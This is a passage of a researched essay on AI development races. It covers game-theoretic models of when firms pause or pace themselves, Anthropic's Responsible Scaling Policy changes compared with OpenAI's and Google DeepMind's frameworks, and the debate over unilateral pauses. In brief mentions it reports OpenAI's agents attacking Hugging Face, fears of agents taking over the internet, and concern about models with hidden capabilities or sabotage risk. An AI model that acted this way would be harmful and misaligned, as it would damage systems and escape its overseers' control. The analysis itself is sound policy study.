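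Earlier in the race, B would carry on even if A stopped. After two years, for example, B would face a gain of 6% and a hazard of 3%. Yet both firms might prefer to stop then. If a year of the rival's progress costs each firm 3% of its profits, a year of progress by both brings each firm three points less than a year of progress alone. The best joint stopping point is where this smaller gain equals the hazard, or 5 − t = 1 + t, which is after two years. Competing for another year and a half raises the total probability of catastrophe from about 4% to 9%. Being able to see each other's progress keeps the firms from racing forever, but they still go further than either would like.

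The result also depends on the danger ending when development does. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only keeps the hazard from rising. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm would then compare its gain with the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. With a 5% discount rate and a hazard of 1%, a permanent one-percentage-point rise costs a firm about 17% of its future profits, so the firms in the example would stop immediately. If the hazard started at 10%, the same rise would cost only 6.7%, because firms already facing a high risk have less to lose, and they would race for about two more years.

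### When news of a stop arrives late

In another version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind, its profits shrink and the hazard continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing until a catastrophe happens is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In other equilibria, both firms stop.

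The delay has to be surprisingly long. Let α be the yearly gain from a firm's own progress, β the yearly loss from its rival's, λ the hazard rate and r the discount rate, all of them constant, with λ larger than α. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least

(λ − α + β) / (r × α).

With a gain of 8%, a loss of 4%, a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 5%, this is 15 years. With a hazard of 20%, it is 40 years. When each firm is certain that the other is acting rationally, even very poor monitoring can be enough.

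Faster news brings a different problem, because each firm would like the other to stop first. A firm that continues until it sees its rival stop ends up slightly ahead, so both may race past the point where they should have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected time they spend racing past that point shrinks towards zero as the delay before each firm learns of the other's stop does. The firm that stops last gains only the progress it makes during that delay, while every further month of racing harms both firms.

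### Doubts about whether a rival will stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. Fudenberg and Koh represent trust as the probability that the rival is a rational firm rather than one that never stops. The table, calculated from their formulas, uses their example of an extremely dangerous technology, which would cause a catastrophe after an average of one period of racing.

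| Average delay | Trust at which firms always race | Trust at which they may stop together or race | Trust at which stopping first can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | Below 6.9% | 6.9–30% | Above 30% |
| 2 periods | Below 8.7% | 8.7–17% | Above 17% |
| 1 period | Below 11.1% | – | Above 11.1% |
| Half a period | Below 7.9% | – | Above 7.9% |

With low trust, a firm that stopped would probably give up its position for nothing, so both race until the catastrophe. With medium trust, they can stop together on an agreed date, but neither would stop first, and racing forever is also an equilibrium. With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out, which makes an endless race between two rational firms less likely. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, and news takes one period on average, the chance of such a race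 is at most 1.5%.

Better monitoring can hurt firms with medium trust. At a trust level of 8%, two firms can stop together when the average delay is four periods. If the delay falls to two periods or one, they always race. They can stop together again only when it falls to half a period.

Faster monitoring helps a firm that stops first, because that firm needs its rival to find out quickly, but it makes firms less willing to stop together on an agreed date. On that date, each firm is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When news is slow, the firm has to go on risking a catastrophe while it waits. Faster news reduces that risk, so firms are less willing to stop without confirmation. An inspection system that improved monitoring only moderately could therefore undermine an agreement to stop on a fixed date.

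The trust levels in the table are low because the technology is so dangerous that racing is worth little. With the earlier yearly figures, a 10% hazard and a one-year delay, firms always race if trust is below 31%. A 20% hazard lowers this threshold to 10%. Monitoring cannot completely replace trust. In the table's example, firms with less than 4.7% trust would race even if news arrived instantly.

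### Keeping pace with safety research

Developers that slow down can usually speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' maximum. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold and positive while that firm is above it.

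Firms that start level at the threshold can race at speed 1 or pace themselves at speed g. If α and β now measure the gain and loss from progress at full speed, racing makes each firm's profits grow by α − β a year, and pacing makes them grow by g(α − β). Joint pacing is therefore at least as profitable as joint racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 4%, pacing is better for both firms when the effective hazard is at least 2% a year.

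This comparison shows which joint outcome the firms prefer. Whether they can sustain it depends on what each could gain by departing from it alone. Below 2%, pacing cannot last, because either firm can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing. Above 2%, pacing can last, but racing may also be an equilibrium. When both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own growth, but its rival also makes less progress. A firm that slows down alone gives up that growth without slowing its rival, so racing remains an equilibrium up to the higher cutoff of (1 − g)α. If α is 10% and β is 6%, that cutoff is 5% a year.

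| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing, with no permanent pacing from a level start |
| 2–5% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

At a constant hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 5%, pacing is worth a third more to each firm than racing, but two firms that expect each other to race will still race. As in an assurance game, each needs a reason to expect the other to show restraint. They can create one by both pacing themselves and threatening to race forever if either speeds up.

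Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms have to give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.8% and 2%. All-out racing would then no longer be an equilibrium at a 3% hazard. But the model leaves out where the safety research comes from, and the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do.

### Hidden progress

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm could therefore race for the length of the lag before its rival noticed. With g at 0.5 and a lag of six months, the firm would gain a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. Its rival could then start racing too, but could not remove the lead.

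In the earlier example, with a constant hazard above the threshold, pacing fails however short the lag is if the hazard is below 2%, and can survive any lag if it is above 5%. Between those values, the longest lag that pacing can survive rises from 13 months at 2.1% to about five and a half years at 2.5% and almost twelve years at 3%. Secrecy therefore does most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

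Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research, a step Amodei has also proposed. In Armstrong and colleagues' single-move model, by contrast, knowing rivals' capabilities made teams less careful. They had no later chance to reward restraint or punish a lack of it, so they could use the information only to judge how much safety to give up.

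### When one side is ahead

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that start at different levels. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. In one example, a leader with a small advantage slows down if the follower will join it in pacing after catching up. If the follower would keep racing instead, slowing down is worth 1.5% less to the leader than racing at once, so the leader races. A leader far above the safety threshold never waits, because it would lose too much growth while the danger continued.

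In Roussel and colleagues' single-move game, a leader could prefer to pause even though the follower raced. A leader that can respond later can also pause until the follower gets close. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, returns to the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a follower that starts six months behind needs about a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less left to copy as the gap closes.

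If the two countries pause together, the visible gap between them stays the same, but computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly restarted after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that restarted after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The leader's time to respond therefore shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries have kept the agreement.

Inspectors can deter cheating even if they might miss a violation. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a violation that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the violator, and a race is worth 1. If the leader discovers a violation in time, a race follows. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the probability of discovery is at least 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the probability that high, and after 19 months the monitoring costs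 more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would prevent any agreement.

Closely matched countries have less time to respond to cheating. If the follower had the leader's computing power but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries were equally capable, one that cheated would take the lead immediately. An agreement could then last only if the cheating country needed a lead of at least seven months to gain a decisive advantage.

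The threat to resume racing also has to be believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own estimate of an 80% risk of catastrophe from racing, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation, so monitoring cannot deter one. After about six months of safety research, racing has become safe enough for the threat to work, but the agreement can then last only until month ten. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. More generally, a pause can become harder to enforce even if both sides comply.

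### A leader that shares its discoveries

A leader could give a follower a reason to stay out of the race instead of threatening it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a leader and a follower doing AI research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, but new technologies sometimes cause accidents that harm both sides. One discovery will produce a transformative AI that gives its owner a lasting advantage, but nobody knows which discovery that will be.

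Under the proposed deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to competing. The follower gets tested technology without paying for the research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is trying out new technology.

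The deal may work only when the gap between leader and follower is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides accept the deal. At three or more, the leader is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Lower stakes can also prevent the deal. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing in this example by three quarters, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share at any gap.

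The leader could also pay the follower not to do research, but the follower would then fall further behind. Eventually it could no longer compete, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing before it is too late, and a leader that expects this will stop paying even earlier, so the deal may collapse at the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the follower stays close enough to return to the race. In other cases, though, only payments work.

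A sharing deal can work even if one side cannot observe the other. A follower could do secret research, but that research might cause an accident that revealed the cheating, and the chance of winning may not be worth the cost. A leader could hide its discoveries, so the deal might instead require it to share something at regular intervals. Both versions of the deal work only for some values of the costs and benefits.

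Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban on spreading the weapons. They added the guarantees on civilian technology after other countries objected, including some close to being able to build a bomb. About 40 countries can now make nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

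The treaty's success is not clear evidence for sharing, because alliances also gave countries a reason to do without nuclear weapons. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite even find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. Knowledge of ordinary AI systems may likewise help a follower build dangerous ones. The deal removes one dangerous project and some of the pressure to hurry, but it leaves the leader free to build transformative AI, so it cannot protect anyone if the leader's own project is too dangerous. Stafford and Trager accept that a complete ban on some research might be better for the most dangerous technologies.

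Wider sharing could slow the leader too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that publish all their capability research immediately. None can get ahead by moving faster. Each company's research also advances the others' systems, so each faces all the danger that its own work adds. In the model, they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The last stage of development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4%. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model covers loss of control but not misuse by people who read the research.

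### More firms, wider losses and different aims

Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms, and trust is harder to establish among more. If each of five firms is independently 90% likely to be willing to stop, each can be only 66% confident that the other four all are. Gan finds that adding companies also makes each one race harder if the total danger stays the same, because each takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for them all, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

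In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, a catastrophe costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. Because the modelled firms ignore those losses, they may stop far too late for everyone else. In the first example, the firms stop after 3.5 years. A firm that also counted losses to other people worth four times its own future profits would weigh the hazard five times as heavily. It would stop when 8 − t = 5 × (1 + t), after six months. The models also leave out the benefits to customers, which would favour going further.

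Finally, the two firms have the same aims and agree about the danger. A rival's progress matters to them only because it reduces their profits, whereas a government might race because it fears what the rival would do with the technology. If the firms disagreed about the hazard, monitoring might not help at all. Suppose pacing is worthwhile only when the effective hazard is above 2%, and one firm puts it at 3% while the other puts it at 1.5%. The more optimistic firm would race even if it could see that its rival was keeping to the agreed pace.

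## How AI companies treat competitors in their safety policies

AI companies have built assumptions about their rivals into their safety policies. The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company first promised to keep its models safe whatever its rivals did, and later replaced that promise with several that depend on how its rivals behave.

### The promise to pause and its replacement

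The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the required level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government proposal, calls this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

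In the introduction to version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on several developers. It says that if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This combines the argument that someone else will build the technology anyway with the claim that the result would be worse without Anthropic.

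Anthropic therefore divided its old rules into two lists. One contains the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which it will promote but "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers differ most from its own plan when it comes to AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that neither the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, nor even the most powerful states could use or steal it to cause one. Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports. The company could complete this plan and still be unable to make the argument it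 recommends.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in an announcement the same day. The first was that test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But longer laboratory trials did not clearly show that the risk was high, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly, and the third was that no company could put some of the safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

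These obstacles might have kept Anthropic from meeting its old rules, but they do not justify continuing to build. Under its 2023 promise, Anthropic would have paused if it could not provide the required safeguards. Only the claim about rivals supports continuing without those safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

### When Anthropic says it would delay

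The latest version is 3.4, from July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on 2 December. An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects what the company will do. The first three rows of the table list these situations, and the last row lists the case they don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
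| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one cannot make the argument | No promise to delay |

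The last row is probably the most realistic. In an earlier example, a developer with a 10% risk of catastrophe raced a rival with a 25% risk, and the absolute risk was 17.5%. If Anthropic were the safer developer, neither promise to delay would apply. If the rival were as safe as Anthropic, the race would be less dangerous, but Anthropic might have to delay. The company can reply that stopping alone achieves least when a careless rival is close behind. That is right on the example's figures, because the absolute risk would rise from 17.5% to 20% if the safer developer left.

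The promise in the first row is also unlikely to bind the company for long. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model five months before anyone else could, and needs eight months to show that it is safe. It would have to delay at first, but after three or four months it might no longer have a significant lead, and the obligation would end before the safety work was finished. The obligation might never begin, since it applies only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have such a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

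Anthropic judges for itself whether any of these situations exists, and says it will often lack the information to be sure and have to use its best judgement. Because the promises require clear or strong evidence, the company may continue when it is unsure. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that all its close rivals have strong safeguards. That is not strong evidence, so it has no duty to delay. Under the opposite rule, it would have to delay unless it had strong evidence that a careless rival was close. A 40% chance of a careless rival is not strong evidence either, so the company would have to delay on the same information.

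The definition of "highly capable" also matters a lot. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has become about twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without major help from AI, and twice as fast as in any sustained period before that help. In that case, automated research must also be a plausible cause, and further acceleration must look likely. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

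According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. That is close to the doubling in the definition, so the company may soon have to decide whether its promises to delay apply. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February, and every change affects that decision.

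The changelog lists no revision of the three situations. Since April, the policy has stated more clearly that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This answers the criticism that the policy ties Anthropic to its competitors' pace, but rivals and the public can't rely on Anthropic to pause in those other circumstances.

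### What Anthropic must publish

The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of danger, Anthropic must assess the "absolute risk", meaning the risk its own models still pose after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The company also commits to acknowledging when a model is significantly dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' systems.

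Anthropic has to publish more if it defends a decision by pointing to its rivals. This rule applies when the company finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. It must then report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits it expects from keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier
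- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and any plans that depend on it. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the marginal risk analysis, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve the report.

These rules make it harder for executives to assure the public that a model is safe while telling each other only that it is no worse than a competitor's. But the rules don't limit the absolute risk that the board and the trust may accept. Anthropic also doesn't have to show that continuing to compete lowers the total risk by any particular amount.

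Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Since April, the trust has also been able to ask for a review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers publish their opinion but cannot stop a model's development or release.

So far, Anthropic has mostly defended its models on their own merits. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from their known faults is low. All eight concern Anthropic's own models and precautions, and none relies on competitors being worse. The marginal argument will matter more if Anthropic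 can no longer support such claims.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for the same kind of capability. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

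In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind notes that some precautions do much less good if only one developer takes them. It presents these precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
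|---|---|---|---|
| What matters about competitors | Whether they are close and how safe they are | Whether one has a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Whether they adopt similar protections |
| Evidence required | Clear or strong, as judged by Anthropic | Rigorous confirmation by OpenAI | No stated standard |
| Effect on safeguards | Can require more than the company's own plan | Can permit less than the normal requirement | Can permit the company not to adopt some of them |

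OpenAI's clause sets binding requirements that the company may relax if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's sets weaker requirements that become stricter if rivals are careful. OpenAI's version is stricter on this point because the company must prove a rival's carelessness before relaxing its rules, while Anthropic doesn't have to delay without proof that its rivals are being careful. In both cases, the company judges the evidence itself.

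Suppose a fourth company releases a highly capable model with poor safeguards. OpenAI could relax its safeguards to slightly above that company's level if it judged that this would hardly change the overall risk. Anthropic would no longer have to match its competitors, because one of them could not make a strong argument for safety. Google DeepMind could point out that others had not adopted similar protections. One careless developer could thus loosen all three policies, and each company could then cite the other two as further evidence that the industry had not followed its recommendations.

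OpenAI's test of overall risk would not reliably prevent this. In the earlier example of five developers, each could truthfully say that its own choice made no difference, although the absolute risk was 20%. Several companies could each pass the test while their combined decisions made the technology much more dangerous.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, with version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle, so he pays less attention to its exact wording than he normally would.

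Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not back out later. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

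In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, supports the critics' reading of Anthropic's first policy. It describes that policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI also credits such company frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says those laws require developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company can meet such a requirement and still weaken its framework.

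Karnofsky's defence is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic hid the possibility of a change, but it is less convincing as a justification for the timing. The earlier warning was about others not keeping similar commitments, whereas Anthropic said in February that it was preparing for a situation that had not yet arisen.

The old rules may also have been about to become harder to follow. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so it was not simply avoiding the work. Still, a promise to pause matters most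 when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as keeping it was about to become harder.

The episode matters for any agreement between developers, because a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next promise has now seen the company revise a prominent one. But Anthropic announced the revision openly and gave its reasons. It also kept weaker commitments that it might be able to meet, which could be more useful than a strict promise that nobody expected it to keep.

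### From safety policies to pacing

Amodei's September essay asked for slower AI development, a milder step than the joint pause that he and Hassabis had spoken of favourably in January. He gave two reasons for the timing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to help build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

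He also saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. He wrote that current models provide a great deal to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom similarly argues that a delay is most useful once researchers have a capable system to work on.

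Amodei committed Anthropic to only one of the three steps in his plan, which is to have outside evaluators check whether the company keeps its promises. The other two steps require other companies and governments to act.

In his November essay, Amodei describes how he thinks one company can influence the rest. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It works best for the leading company, but he admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

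Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes Anthropic's method of encouraging rivals to copy its safety practices but thinks its strategy as a whole is not worthwhile. By building faster, Anthropic also encourages rivals to race. If its practices are far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, the industry gains too little safety to make up for the extra speed. He adds that Amodei himself says the method still works for a company that isn't in the lead. Amodei's case for staying at the frontier therefore depends on the extra influence from being first outweighing the harm from the added speed. Amodei offers Anthropic's record as evidence, but nobody has measured either effect.

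### What the companies have done and what they ask of others

By the end of November, Anthropic had taken several steps without waiting for its rivals. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if its safety and security work was not ready. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also kept one model from full internal use. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

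None of this followed from the appendix on competitors. Amodei said the training delay was not a response to any incident, and described six weeks as very substantial in such a close race. Anthropic was more cautious than its written policy required. The delay shows that a company can pause part of its work for a while even if its rivals do not, though six weeks is too short to test the claim that a longer pause would hand control to less careful rivals. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, and their price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though many other things affect a share price.

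| Step | Already taken | Requested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic gives them employee-like access | Governments should require this of every leading company |
| Wait before a new model helps build its successors | Anthropic waits 14 days | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Delays in training | Anthropic's six weeks or more; OpenAI's pause in September | Common limits on the pace of progress |
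| Limits on how capable AI may become | None | OpenAI proposes that developers agree on them |
| Full pause | None | Amodei would support one that was global, verifiable and included China |

The 14-day wait attracted the most criticism, partly because Amodei had recommended a much longer one for everyone. During the wait, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities, but may use it for safety research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

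Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that after self-improvement takes off, AI would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. For example, if the new model would have doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would set the company back by only seven days. The table applies this calculation to six generations.

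| Wait for each model | Total waiting time | Delay if each new model doubles research speed | Delay if each adds 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. On these assumptions, even a 90-day wait would gain a year only if each new model more than tripled the speed of research. Waiting periods help most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks they are most needed, but they could not provide the time he wants without other measures. He calls the 14-day wait a small first step and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

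OpenAI's 30 November proposal for common limits concerns how capable AI becomes rather than how long companies wait. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But OpenAI says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and the proposal does not commit the company to stop unilaterally at any limit.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's results on OpenAI's suggested measure, text prediction. He offered to collaborate but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A model trained this way can become much better at the tasks without predicting text any better, so a company could stay below the limit while its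 models became more dangerous. Agreeing on a limit in principle will not slow companies down until they also agree on what to measure.

### A pause only with China

Amodei wrote in a post on 6 December that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should adopt a full pause unilaterally. He wrote that the industry should join a truly global and verifiable pause that included China, if one were possible. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as calling the chances of China joining "very low" and adding "but we should try".

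Amodei thinks a worldwide slowdown is more realistic. According to *不單方暫停AI 阿莫代：除非中國也停* (林, 2026), he wants the United States to hold China back through chip export controls, action against distillation and better security at AI companies. He also expects the Chinese government to slow its own developers somewhat, because it sees AI as a political threat. Narrower agreements might still be possible, such as a crisis hotline and a ban on using AI for biological weapons.

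According to Reuters, Amodei estimates that a global pause would gain an extra year or two for safety research. 林 reports the same estimate for the restrictions on China combined with the limited agreements. The difference matters because Amodei considers the pause very unlikely and the restrictions achievable. Even if the restrictions lengthened the American lead by a year, safety research would gain that year only if American companies used it to slow down.

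They have not yet agreed to do so, and a law could require it. The critic Charlie Bullock complained that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the proposals in Amodei's essays. Critics also attacked a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill, dated October, because it would have overridden many state laws. 林 reports that Amodei took responsibility for the draft and admitted that he had not read it closely. He listed five requirements that Anthropic would support in law:

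- internal risk assessments
- compulsory testing and audits
- outside evaluators with employee-like access
- waiting periods to slow self-improvement
- safety checks that control the pace of development

All five would bind Anthropic's American rivals as well as Anthropic, and none depends on what China does.

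## Stopping alone, stopping on conditions, or staying in the race

Until such a law exists, a careful company has to decide for itself whether to keep building. One answer is to stop at once and tell the public why. Alexander (2026) called this "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", or SURA, and argued against it in *Against SURA*. The replies over the next five weeks covered most of the arguments about racing.

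As Alexander describes it, SURA makes three demands. Companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their worried employees should resign, even those who work on safety or think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI, even if it expects China to continue.

### Saving the lead for later

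Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best. Under what he calls Plan A, the pause would last for decades if possible while researchers worked on alignment, meaning how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Under Plan C, which applies if a global pause is impossible, the leading safety-minded companies would pause together to work on alignment, then release their system just before the nearest company that did not share their concern for safety overtook them.

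The joint pause would come at the last moment so that researchers could work with AI systems just short of superintelligence. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped. A careful company that stops today would give up the lead it needs for Plan C and, in his view, do little or nothing to make Plan A more likely.

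How much it would give up depends on the size of the lead. Alexander gives the examples of a six-month lead for a single company and a two-month lead for two companies together. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than one month.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander and adds an argument about timing. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so a pause now would waste the lead. Trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take bigger risks to stay in front. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post. Decker says that this did not influence it.)

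### Stopping with the option to restart

Few people defend SURA in exactly the form Alexander attacks. In an earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he wrote that almost nobody wanted a unilateral pause, and quoted prominent campaigners who were asking for an international one. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander's conclusions do not hold for a more careful kind of unilateral pause.

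In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. It might stop only its largest training runs, or small experiments as well. It moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others do not follow its pause.

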